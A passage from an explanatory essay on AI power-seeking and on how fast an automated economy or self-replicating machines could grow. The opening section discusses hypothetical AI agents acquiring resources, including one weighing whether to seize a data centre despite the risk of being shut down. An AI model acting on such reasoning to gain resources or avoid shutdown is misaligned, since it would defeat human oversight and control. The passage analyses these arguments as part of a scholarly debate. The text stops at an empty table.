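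The problem becomes less serious as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position, whatever the agent's goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most agents within reach of it would be tempted, unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. In a world of many strong rivals, seeking power is risky and rules out other good options, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of relatively little use in predicting what an AI will do in such a world.

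An agent can have power in this sense without taking any from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any suggestion, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney expects conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

### Goals that need only moderate resources

Many ordinary goals don't seem to require many resources. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that whether an action promotes a goal depends on the alternative it is compared with. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal better than acquiring none. But agents will rarely face that choice, and people could prevent it by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income. The worrying claim is that extreme amounts are better than moderate ones, and Sharadin thinks this is false for many goals.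 Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner store does as well with one dollar as with a million.

Gallow has a similar example, in which Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would only delay the milk.

A defender of the resource drive can answer that a million dollars might help a little, for instance if the store turned out to be closed. Whether such small gains matter depends on what the agent must give up to get them. If an agent wants 1,000 paperclips and is 99.9% certain of getting them, another million paperclips would be worth nothing to it, but better equipment for making and checking the 1,000 might raise its certainty to 99.99%. Like Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips, it would want even that small gain if it could get the resources without giving up anything it values.

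It would accept very little risk for that gain, however. Suppose it would have to seize a data centre, with some chance q that people shut it down before it finishes. The agent gains only if

(1 − q) × 0.9999 > 0.999,

which requires q to be below about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. The agent in Tarsney's setting, which could raise its chances from 60% to 80%, would have accepted a risk of almost one in four.

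Shutdown is much less of a threat to the agent once the paperclips exist. The agent would then lose only its remaining chances to check them, unless people would also destroy the paperclips.

How reassuring this is depends on which goals people give AI systems. Fetching milk is a limited task, but a company might also tell an agent to earn as much money as it can, which is open-ended. Sharadin replies that nobody has given a reason to expect most of a superintelligence's goals to need extreme resources. That is a fair criticism of arguments that claim to assume nothing about goals, but it is less reassuring as a forecast because companies can choose to set open-ended goals.

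### Impatience

An agent might also decline to expand because the benefits would come too late. The mailing-list post *Re: Darwinian extropy* reports Dan Clemmensen's suggestion that superintelligences might not colonise space because they think so fast. Travel between stars would seem extremely slow to them, so they would heavily discount its benefits.

Bostrom discusses a related argument in note 17 of his 2012 paper. Because nothing travels faster than light, an agent's territory can grow only polynomially, for example with the square or cube of time. Exponential discounting eventually outpaces any such growth, so it might seem that the agent would at some point stop expanding.

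Bostrom's answer, as already noted, is that the costs shrink as well. If a probe launched at time t costs c and brings in resources R after a further d years, then at a discount rate r its value today is

e^(−rt) × (R × e^(−rd) − c).

The launch date t appears only in the first factor, which is always positive, so whether the probe is worth launching depends on the part in brackets. That part will be the same in a hundred million years as it is now, provided R, c and d don't change.

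The delay d still matters a great deal. If a probe brings in 1,000 times the resources used to launch it, it is worth launching when the discount rate r is below 6.9/d. That limit is 6.9% a year for a delay of 100 years and 0.069% for 10,000 years. An agent with a discount rate of 3% would therefore launch the 100-year probe at any date but would never launch the 10,000-year one. If Clemmensen's agent thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person and discounts by 1% for each year it experiences, its rate is about 10 per calendar year, and it would turn down even a thousandfold return that took longer than about eight months.

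Impatience is a weaker reason to doubt that an AI would expand on Earth. If factories can multiply at a rate of 0.69 a year, any agent with a lower discount rate gains by reinvesting. The faster factories can multiply, the more impatient an agent must be to prefer using up its resources at once.

### What both sides accept

Both sides accept that resources would help with many goals, and neither expects an AI to acquire them no matter what. Omohundro and Bostrom allowed for exceptions from the start. Gallow concedes that the convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth", and Thorstad mainly disputes that AIs would pursue resources to the degree needed to disempower humanity. The sceptics also do not argue that it would be safe to build an agent with an open-ended goal, little concern for people and a realistic chance of overwhelming power.

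They disagree about how likely anyone is to build such an agent, and reasoning about all possible goals can't settle the question. Gallow calls for empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to desire, if they desire anything. Tarsney doesn't claim that AI systems' goals will resemble a random draw, and he thinks it's unclear whether alignment will be hard. But he points out that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry.

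## The view that an automated economy could double every year

How quickly an AI, or a company that owned one, could expand if it tried depends on how fast factories, mines and power stations can be used to build more of the same. Several people have tried to calculate how long a fully automated economy using today's machines and methods would take to double. Their answers cluster around one year, compared with about 23 years for a healthy economy today.

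### Why free labour makes such a difference

Today a shortage of workers limits how much an economy can usefully reinvest. The United States produced about $19.5 trillion of goods and services in 2017, using what Binder counts as about $34 trillion of productive capital, including public roads and water systems. If the country had turned all of that output into new capital and had enough workers to use it, its capital stock would have grown by roughly 57% in the first year, minus whatever wore out.

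An economy can't turn services such as haircuts and hospital visits into steel mills, so much of the work in the detailed estimates goes into finding out how quickly it could produce the things factories need.

Economic theory supports the general point. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself greatly raise growth, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. If only research were automated, people would still have to build and run the machines that AI designed.

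In their study for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the change into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct people who still do the physical work. They think this could raise physical output roughly tenfold, but only once, because good instructions make each worker more productive without adding workers. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, so output can go into making more robots and growth compounds, with a doubling time that starts at about a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, which they expect to be much faster.

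The tenfold gain is the more surprising of these figures, but it matters less. A factor of ten is a little over three doublings, so if the first stage achieved nothing, robot factories that doubled every year would make up the difference in three to four years, provided the first ones could still be built.

### Robots and computers in place of workers

Binder leaves out the first stage and starts with AI that can already do people's work. The usual definitions of such AI cover only remote desk work. Binder argues that it would come to do physical work too, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and an AI with those skills could learn to control a machine.

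The machines themselves have existed for decades. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Some amputees farm and weld with a hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. So crude hands are good enough when a competent person controls them. But that person has a lifetime of practice moving objects, so we can't infer from these cases how soon an AI would be as good. Current AI systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

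If the control problem is solvable, humanoid robots should be cheap, because they use roughly the same materials and parts as cars. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the series of technical posts that contains the full calculation, Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot costs $30,000 and works almost every hour of the year, replacing people who cost $30 an hour. The robot would then do about $260,000 of work a year (8,760 hours × $30) and pay for itself in about six weeks.

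This calculation leaves out repairs and electricity, and it assumes that the robot works as fast as a person. But even a robot that cost four times as much and worked at half the speed would pay for itself in eleven months.

A payback time of six weeks doesn't mean the economy could double every six weeks. The owner could spend the earnings on more robots only if factories had the spare capacity to make them, and those factories need steel, machine tools and electricity. As robots became common, competition would also push the price of their work down towards the cost of providing it.

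The robots need computers to think for them, and so do the AIs that replace office workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* takes a server with eight AI chips, which costs about $425,000 once the building, cooling and power supply are included. Binder combines this with the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power that would match a human brain, 10¹⁵ operations per second. People work only about 2,000 hours a year, so a server that ran day and night could replace about 130 of them. At $30 an hour they would cost $7.8 million a year, and the server would pay for itself in just under three weeks. (The series says about a week, which doesn't fit its own figures.)

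The plausible range for Carlsmith's estimate spans four orders of magnitude. If matching a person took a hundred times as much computing power, one server would replace only 1.3 workers and would need more than five years to pay for itself. Binder regards the brain's computation as a loose upper bound, since AI already does many tasks with less. Even so, the low cost of machine thinking is one of the less certain inputs to the calculation.

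### How to calculate the growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. The table for aluminium smelting, for example, lists how much electricity, ore and machining smelters buy for each dollar of aluminium they sell. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. Economists can use both to calculate what the economy would have to produce, directly and indirectly, to expand.

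In a toy economy with two industries, a machine shop can build one new machine a year for each machine it has, and each new machine contains a tonne of steel. Each machine in the steel mill makes four tonnes of steel a year. To build 100 machines a year, the economy needs 100 machines in the shop and 25 in the mill, or 125 in all. If it reinvests everything, its stock of machines grows at 100/125, or 0.8 a year. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, it must use 12.5 of the new ones as replacements, and growth falls to 0.7. This is the economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest that any division of machines between the shop and the mill could sustain.

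With hundreds of industries the same reasoning gives

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x.

Here x is a list of how much each industry produces. A·x is what the industries use up in making those goods, D·x is what they need to replace worn-out capital, and g·B·x is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. Consumption doesn't appear because the economy reinvests everything. In a connected economy, every industry can produce a positive amount at only one value of g, the von Neumann growth rate.

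*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this to the 2017 American tables, the latest detailed set, which cover about 400 industries. Binder replaces human labour in each industry with computing services, plus robots where the work is physical. Two further industries make the robots and run the data centres. The result depends on how many hours a week the plants run. "Emergency use" below means round-the-clock operation, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.

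| How intensively plants run | Growth rate if labour is free | With robots and computers at the expected cost | With both at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current use | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full production within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency use | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of every week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows. At emergency use and the expected costs, the growth rate of 0.79 a year gives a doubling time of about ten and a half months.

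In the table's last column, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers cuts growth at emergency use by more than two-fifths and lengthens the doubling time to a year and a half. That is a larger effect than Binder later suggested in an article of August 2026, where he wrote that even a tenfold rise would not significantly change the growth rate. The broad conclusion still holds, because growth would be about fifteen times that of a healthy modern economy.

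Binder's economy would have a very different mix of industries from the present one. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts construction at 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% now. Machinery would rise from 1.1% to 17.1% and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot factories would account for only 1.4%, because most of the effort goes into making the buildings, tools and materials that the robots work with. These shares are only rough because they use today's prices, which would change a great deal.

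In 1945 Leontief used the tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the projection was right to within a couple of percentage points. This is good evidence that the method captures how industries depend on one another during ordinary growth. But an economy that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in five years, and nobody has been able to test the method on growth that fast.

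The result doesn't seem to be limited to the United States, though, since Binder gets similar rates for other industrial countries. The American rate at current use falls from 0.61 to 0.54 when the data cover only 45 industries, but that drop is small compared with the gap between these rates and today's growth.

### Waiting for factories to open

The calculation so far assumes that new capital becomes productive as soon as it is made. In practice, steel and concrete may sit on a building site for a year before the factory opens. This delay matters little when the economy grows at 3% a year, but much more when it doubles every ten months, because the same materials could otherwise have helped produce a great deal more in that year.

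A model with a single industry makes the effect easier to see. Suppose that each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, but the new capital becomes useful only after L years. The capital that starts work today comes from output L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

g = a × e^(−gL).

Since g appears on both sides of the equation, one has to find it by trial. With a = 0.9 and a lag of three months, g = 0.75 works, because 0.9 × e^(−0.1875) is about 0.75. The table lists g for other lags, and for an economy whose machines are twice as productive.

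| Construction lag | Growth rate when a = 0.9 | Growth rate when a = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 3 months | 0.75 | 1.30 |
| 6 months | 0.65 | 1.06 |
| 1 year | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 2 years | 0.40 | 0.57 |

At a = 0.9, a two-year lag cuts growth by more than half, lengthening the doubling time to about 21 months. It also removes much of the benefit of better machines. Doubling their productivity raises growth by nearly three-quarters when the lag is three months, but by only about two-fifths when it is two years. Lags are therefore a moderate problem for the view that the economy could double every year, and a much larger one for the expectation that better technology will make it double every month.

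The full calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a similar pattern. Growth at emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.68 if buildings have a lag of six months and equipment has none, and to 0.49 if the lag for buildings is two years. Buildings and equipment make up roughly equal parts of the capital in this economy, so delays in delivering machine tools slow growth about as much as equally long delays in construction.

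Most factories now take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build most factories in three to six months. The average lag between using a material and opening the factory would then be about half that, because builders use materials throughout construction.

Binder later gave each industry its own lag, based on how long its projects take, and obtained 0.68 a year. This assumes that regulatory delays disappear and that every builder matches the fastest times anyone has achieved. The second assumption is demanding because a record usually reflects an experienced team on a favourable site, and an economy that doubled every year would start as many factories each year as it already had.

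### If people consume part of the output

People would want to consume some of what the machines produced. Binder calculates that if they consumed half of output and reinvested the rest, the economy would double every 20 months. Consumption would grow at the same rate, so people would not have to go without for long.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* also works out how much people might choose to save, using the standard economic model of a planner who weighs consumption now against consumption later. In that model the best growth rate is

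g = (λ − ρ) / θ,

where λ is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Most estimates of θ lie between 1 and 2. With θ = 1.5, ρ = 0.10 and a von Neumann rate of 0.59, the formula gives about 0.33, which means reinvesting a little over half of output.

The next table adds the adjustments row by row. The second row doubles the capital needed for mining and includes the cost of replacing fossil fuels. The third adds average lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

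| Costs included so far | Current use | Emergency use | Every hour of every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy costs | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With everything included, the doubling time at emergency use is about 2.2 years. "Doubling every year" therefore describes what the machines could do if their owners reinvested nearly everything. How much the owners would reinvest depends as much on politics and on rivalry between firms and states as on their own preferences. Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high.

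### Getting there from today's economy

All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mixture of industries. If 60 of the toy economy's 125 machines are in the shop and 65 are in the steel mill, the shop can build only 60 new machines in the first year. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.48 instead of 0.8, even though the mill could make far more steel than the economy needs. Growth approaches 0.8 only as new machines go to the shop.

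The United States has a similar problem on a larger scale. It has plenty of restaurants, homes and offices but comparatively few factories that make machine tools. Binder used a simplified version of the tables with 71 industries to model how a planner might move from the present mix of industries to the fast-growing one. In his model, electricity generation, which limits almost everything else, doubles in about four years and then again in another two. The number of robots rises from nearly zero to tens of millions within a few years.

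Industries would grow at very different speeds. Binder finds that the output of machinery and metals could double within months, because only a small part of today's economy produces them and the rest can redirect resources towards them. Electricity would grow more slowly because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital per unit of output. In the most favourable case, with emergency use and no construction lags, its first doubling takes 2.4 years. A half-year lag and a savings rate of 50% lengthen that to 4.3 years, with the second doubling 2.3 years later. In all these cases, people's consumption never falls below its present level.

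Binder found that converting existing buildings and machines would save the economy a few months at most. People are using most of this capital, and much of what the fast-growing economy doesn't need is housing, which is poorly suited to use as factories.

A much smaller initial investment would delay the growth by only several years. In a simpler model, Binder has investors divert part of national output into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests all its own output. If they divert 13%, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. With the smaller investment, the automated sector starts about 130 times smaller, a gap it closes in about seven doublings of roughly a year each. A country that invested little at first would therefore delay the growth but not prevent it, unless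 it also stopped the automated sector from reinvesting.

Binder expects that in the early years investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, raising the prices of physical goods. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in manufacturing while the boom lasted.

Unlike real investors, the planner in the 71-industry model knows from the first day that full automation works and which industries will run short, and it never builds the wrong plant. Real firms would have to learn this from prices and mistakes. On the other hand, the model starts from the present economy, whereas a country might have many more robots, power stations and chip factories by the time AI could do all its work. The first simplification tends to overstate growth and the second to understate it, and Binder doesn't try to say which effect is larger.

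### Production methods for cheap labour

The calculations so far assume the production methods of 2017, which suit an economy where labour is expensive and capital is cheap. In Binder's robot economy, the reverse is true. Replacing a worker costs about 8% of their wage, while capital is in great demand because it can reproduce so quickly. Binder therefore asked how much faster the economy could grow if factories used other methods that exist now or have existed in the past.

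Some savings come from removing things that only people need. A mining company without human employees doesn't need offices, canteens, drivers' cabs or a payroll department. Removing such costs raises the growth rate, with sector lags included, from 0.68 to 0.88. Binder is more confident about this step than about the others, understandably, since the tables list most of these costs.

A second saving comes from building things to wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years. The machine's output in later decades would hardly matter, so a cheaper one with a shorter life would be better. Engineers may be limited in how far they can take this, because some parts can't get much thinner or lighter without failing. Binder also assumes that AI managers would bring average factories closer to the best ones, and that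 factories would replace some specialised equipment with robot labour. With all four changes, growth reaches 1.28 a year, or 1.41 if engineers make capital as cheap as Binder thinks possible.

US input-output tables, which go back to 1947, provide a separate check. They imply that if labour were free, the 1947 economy could have grown more than twice as fast as the 2017 economy. Technology has improved since 1947, but much of the improvement consisted of replacing workers with machines. In Binder's illustration, a 1947 steel mill employs fifty people and a 2017 mill employs five, but the newer mill needs far more machinery for each tonne of steel. Once robots can do the work of the extra forty-five people at little cost, the older mill becomes the better investment.

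Binder let the model choose the cheapest method for each of up to 97 goods from five sets of tables, for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Each method comes with the other methods of its year, so a 1972 smelter must also use the construction methods and law firms of 1972. Robots and computers come from 2017. Growth is 1.12 a year when the model includes only goods that can be compared in physical units and leaves out facilities for human workers. Adding goods that can be compared only by inflation-adjusted value, along with better management and shorter-lived capital, raises growth to between 1.69 and 1.84 a year.

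Binder's central range of 1 to 2 a year is based on these results. The lower end has much better support than the upper end, which requires several uncertain improvements to work together. Going back to older methods may also have hidden drawbacks. Some of the extra equipment in a modern plant limits pollution or prevents accidents, and a country might want to keep it even if no people worked inside. These rates also depend on full reinvestment and don't include a new estimate of the cost of mining poorer ores.

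### What has to exist already

Binder's growth rates all begin after the hardest invention, once AI can do every job in the production chain and engineers have finished the research needed to make robots reliable. The tables don't help estimate when that will happen, or whether automation would reach every job at about the same time or leave a few to humans for years.

This explains much of the apparent conflict with economists who expect AI to add little to growth. Binder cites a well-known estimate that AI would add about 1% to American output over a decade, and points out that the estimate essentially assumes AI keeps its 2023 abilities for the whole period. It therefore doesn't show how fast a fully automated economy could grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion* goes further and argues that any forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation won't happen.

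That is too strong, because the tables give averages for broad industries. Each industry contains thousands of products, and the calculation is done as if all of them could expand in proportion. A shortage of one specialised machine, which the tables would not show, could hold up a whole industry until somebody built more of those machines or found a substitute. Someone could accept full automation and still expect slower growth if such shortages were common and took years to clear. People who expect slow growth suggest several possible bottlenecks, including advanced chips and poorer ores.

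Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The basic calculation leaves out new inventions and the savings that usually come from producing in larger volumes. Within a few doublings there would be far more AI researchers than human ones, and Binder expects the AI researchers to change production methods long before the economy ran out of minerals. In that case the rates for 2017 technology would apply only to the first few years.

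## The view that machines could double in weeks or days

Binder's range of 1 to 2 a year covers only production methods that American industry has used at some point since 1947. Several writers think better machines could double in weeks, days or hours. The machines they have in mind range from thin solar panels to factories smaller than a living cell, and the fastest are the furthest from anything people can build today.

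### Energy payback time as a ceiling

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it needs to produce the energy that was spent on building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all its output goes into making more panels, the stock can grow by only a tenth a day, so it needs about seven days to double (0.69 × 10). An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than this, however cheap everything else becomes:

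growth rate ≤ 1 / energy payback time.

Binder calculated payback times from the 2017 tables, assuming that robots did the work, plants ran at emergency levels and no facilities were needed for human workers. That economy could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year if it kept using fossil fuels. If it ran on electricity from today's solar panels, the rate would fall to 0.48, a doubling time of 17 months. Solar power would take 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it, whereas machine tools, steel and computing would each reproduce themselves in a month or less. Burning fossil fuels at the pace required for the faster growth would release vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before the reserves ran out.

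### Solar panels that last one year

Most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubled every few months, the later years of a panel's life would hardly matter, so in June 2026 Binder designed a power system whose parts last only one year. Its panel is a plastic film, slightly heavier than office paper, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. The film contains two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a type of crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

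A square metre of this film takes 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it takes about 28 hours to deliver as much energy as was used to make it. Including batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of transmission raises that time to 10.4 days, with cables, converters and pylons accounting for nearly two-thirds of it.

The factories that make all this also take energy to build. A slow-growing economy can spread that energy over decades of output, but in a fast-growing one most factories are new. For example, Binder's aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the metal it produces in a year takes 62. The cell must therefore run for about 16 days before the energy used to make its metal matches the energy used to make the cell. Adding up such figures for 36 processes gives

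payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × g,

where g is the growth rate per day. Faster growth raises the payback time because the economy has had less time to use its factories. At the ceiling, g times the payback time equals 1, which gives g = 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year.

| What the calculation includes | Highest growth rate per year | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| The power system only | 35 | 7 days |
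| The power system and its factories | 20 | 13 days |
| The same, with construction and processing lags | 16 | 16 days |
| Factories that need as much capital as today's, without lags | 7.8 | 32 days |

Even if moving materials across each link in the supply chain took twelve days, the doubling time would still be about a month or less.

Some of the parts are unproven. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have converted 28% of sunlight into electricity, and Binder assumes 25% for finished panels, but nobody yet makes them at the necessary scale. The batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron, rely on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year, or 8,760 hours. A simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency from about 55% to 50%, so this problem looks manageable. Binder also used an AI model, Claude,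 to estimate each factory's weight and construction time. These are designs on paper, and real plants usually need more than the lightest equipment that could do the job.

Caesium for the panels would also run short early. A system producing 100 terawatts, between five and six times what the world uses now, would need more caesium than known reserves contain. An economy doubling every 16 days would grow from today's energy use to that level in about six weeks. Binder thinks engineers could design panels without caesium.

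More importantly, the maximum growth rate of a whole economy can be far below that of any single sector. In the 2017 economy with fossil fuels, the slowest sector could by itself grow at 9 a year, but the whole economy could grow at only 1.15. If energy were free, that would rise to about 1.5, a doubling time of five and a half months. To double in weeks, an economy would need similar improvements in the machines that make everything else. Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains and whose limits are harder to calculate from physics.

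### Learning to make robots faster

Davidson and Hadshar have a more general reason to expect robots and factories to improve. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it, a pattern known as a learning curve. If an automated economy doubled its stock of robots every year, it would gain experience very quickly, so each doubling should take less time than the one before.

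The strength of the effect depends on how much machine time each doubling saves. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and each doubling cuts the machine time needed to make a robot and its share of the factories by a fixed percentage. The percentages below are only illustrations.

| Saving from each doubling | Time for the first ten doublings | Doubling time after that |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 12 months |
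| 5% | 8 years | 7 months |
| 10% | 6.5 years | 4 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 6 weeks |

If the saving stayed at 20%, the formula would allow an unlimited number of doublings within five years, so the saving must shrink at some point, as it already has in some industries. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and Binder notes that these ratios have hardly changed in decades.

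Davidson and Hadshar's argument also depends on factories learning to produce the same output with fewer machines and in less time. Much of what American industry learned after 1947 was how to replace workers with machines, and more learning of that kind would do little for a robot economy. Factories would have every reason to save machines and time once labour was nearly free, but we can't infer from historical learning curves how quickly they would succeed.

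### Smaller machines

Shrinking the equipment can also speed up production. A cutting tool moving at the same speed crosses a part one-fifth as long in one-fifth of the time. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, by the engineer Carl Feynman (2024), uses this to estimate how quickly a miniature machine shop could copy itself. The shop would be a metal box one metre on each side, weighing about 50 kilograms and full of robot arms and small machine tools, with most of its software running in a distant data centre.

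The estimate starts from a human machinist, who would need about a year to make all the equipment in an ordinary machine shop. Equipment at one-fifth scale works five times as fast. The robot arms never sleep, which makes them another four times faster, but they are clumsier than a person, so Carl Feynman doubles the time. The result is

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks.

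Some equipment doesn't shrink well. Electric motors and ovens have to be larger in proportion, and a small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly, so one full-sized steel mill would have to serve thousands of the boxes. At first the boxes can make only small parts, so Carl Feynman proposes having them multiply while they are small and build larger machines at the end.

The bigger problem is that the box can't make everything it needs. Each copy requires about a kilogram of electronics, wire, grinding wheels and other supplies from outside. Under the plan, there would be a billion boxes after three years, and they would need a million tonnes of these supplies, half of it during the last five weeks. The chip industry would have to keep up, and its factories are among the hardest to shrink or simplify. Five weeks is therefore the doubling time of a machine shop that can get all the outside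 supplies it needs, and an economy that had to make everything itself would take longer to double.

Readers of the post raised practical objections too. One had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate machining. Its machines often ran unattended for six hours or more, but people still had to step in. Another pointed out that manufacturers use carbide tools and plastic parts because they are cheaper than all-steel ones, so a box built mainly from steel would lose some efficiency. Carl Feynman accepts that loss in return for a shorter list of supplies.

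Freitas and Merkle provide some independent evidence on the effect of size, comparing replication times for 126 species and nine actual or proposed machines. Over nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass, replication time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass, so something 10,000 times lighter copies itself about ten times as fast. Their trend line gives about a year and a half for a 50-kilogram replicator, some fifteen times longer than the estimate for the machine shop. The line is a rough guide because, as Freitas and Merkle explain, the figures for mammals are gestation times, which leave out growing up, while those for bacteria are the times between cell divisions. They expect replication time for machines to rise somewhat more steeply with mass, in proportion to the machine's length, as Carl Feynman also assumes.

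### Comparisons with living things

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman uses comparisons with how fast organisms multiply to suggest that a doubling time of a few months for an automated economy could be conservative. The fastest bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes and the fastest algae in about two hours. A fruit fly population can double in a few days, and a rat population in about six weeks.

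Bacteria show that a complete set of manufacturing equipment can copy itself in minutes, but only in warm, nutrient-rich surroundings. Algae are a closer match for an industrial economy because they live on sunlight, air, water and minerals. But they can't supply electricity, form large rigid structures or send energy over long distances.

Fruit flies and rats are better evidence about complexity. A fly has eyes, wings and a brain, and a rat has bones and can handle small objects, so fast reproduction doesn't require a simple body. However, both eat food made by other organisms, much as the miniature machine shop relies on chips from elsewhere. The six-week figure for rats therefore doesn't include the time it takes to grow the wheat they eat.

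Animals also grow in a way that no factory can yet copy. Each cell contains its own molecular machinery, and in a rat billions of cells work at the same time. Biology is therefore more direct evidence for fast doubling by nanotechnology than by robots that bolt steel parts together.

### The case for nanotechnology

In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build objects by moving reactive molecules into exact positions, a method called mechanosynthesis. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, reports Drexler's estimate that such a manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. Freitas estimates a minimum of about 100 seconds for a much simpler device with some 70 million atoms and two arms, each placing about a million molecules a second.

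Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this view in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. They start from algae, which are microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves. Algae, like all cells, contain ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and assemble the proteins they specify, so general-purpose factories at this scale are clearly possible.

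Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that engineers could do much better than evolution. Evolution works by small changes, each of which must be useful by itself, so it rarely produces a machine that is useless until its last part is in place. It also builds mostly with proteins, which fold into shape through forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond. Engineers have neither restriction, so they could use ribosomes to make the first proteins, use those proteins to help assemble tools from stronger materials, and use those tools to make better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think the eventual factories could double every hour, using sunlight and air.

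They acknowledge that physical possibility doesn't prove that engineers can build something. They guess that a superintelligence could do it because they think the difficulty is mostly intellectual and that experiments would need fairly little time. This is the weakest part of their case, since we can't infer from the existence of ribosomes how many failed experiments it would take to get from a protein to a diamond-building machine. Their wider argument about AI doesn't depend on nanotechnology.

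### Smalley's objections and Drexler's reply

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 he raised two objections to machines that build atom by atom, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and a machine would need to control all of them. But its fingers would also be made of atoms, so too few of them would fit around the reaction. Even if enough did fit, the atoms being moved would often stick to the fingers.

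Drexler replied that he had never proposed separate fingers for every atom. In his designs, the machine carries a reactive molecule to the right place, where it reacts through ordinary chemistry. Enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without the fingers Smalley described, so molecular assembly can't require fingers.

Smalley developed his case in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003. He argued that machines that worked like enzymes would need water around them, and enzymes in water don't make steel or silicon crystals. If the machines worked without water, Drexler had to say what chemistry they would use, because simply pushing two molecules together wouldn't reliably produce the intended reaction. Drexler answered that precise positioning would do what enzymes and the water around them do in cells, by bringing the right parts together and keeping others apart.

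Drexler is more convincing on the first argument, because ribosomes show that some molecular assemblers work. Ribosomes don't settle the second, because no organism builds diamond in dry conditions by mechanical positioning. The dispute is about error rates and how many different reactions such a machine could perform. A device that repeatedly built one of its own parts from simple molecules, with few enough errors for the part to work, would answer much of Smalley's criticism.

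Current technology falls well short of a general-purpose machine that copies itself. Laboratories can make proteins to order, chip factories can add layers one atom thick, and since 1989 researchers have used the tip of a scanning microscope to move single atoms. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described such a machine as still to be invented, and in June 2026 Binder left it out of the solar calculations as speculative.

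The energy ceiling would also apply to nanotechnology. Machines that store power overnight and send it across a country would need batteries and cables whatever their size, and Binder thinks those would keep the doubling time for energy at weeks. Machines that did all their work on the spot could be faster, because only the thickness of the solar collector would matter, and Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days for them. The limit is lower still for separate machines the size of dust specks. By Freitas's figures, one with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre has so little mass for the sunlight it catches that it could collect the energy for a copy of itself in 3 to 15 hours.

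### How fast replicators could consume the biosphere

Drexler warned in the 1980s that tiny replicators might escape and turn living things into copies of themselves, the "gray goo" scenario. Freitas tried to work out how fast that could happen and found that the speed depends mostly on what limits the replicators.

| Case | Main limit | Time |
|---|---|---|
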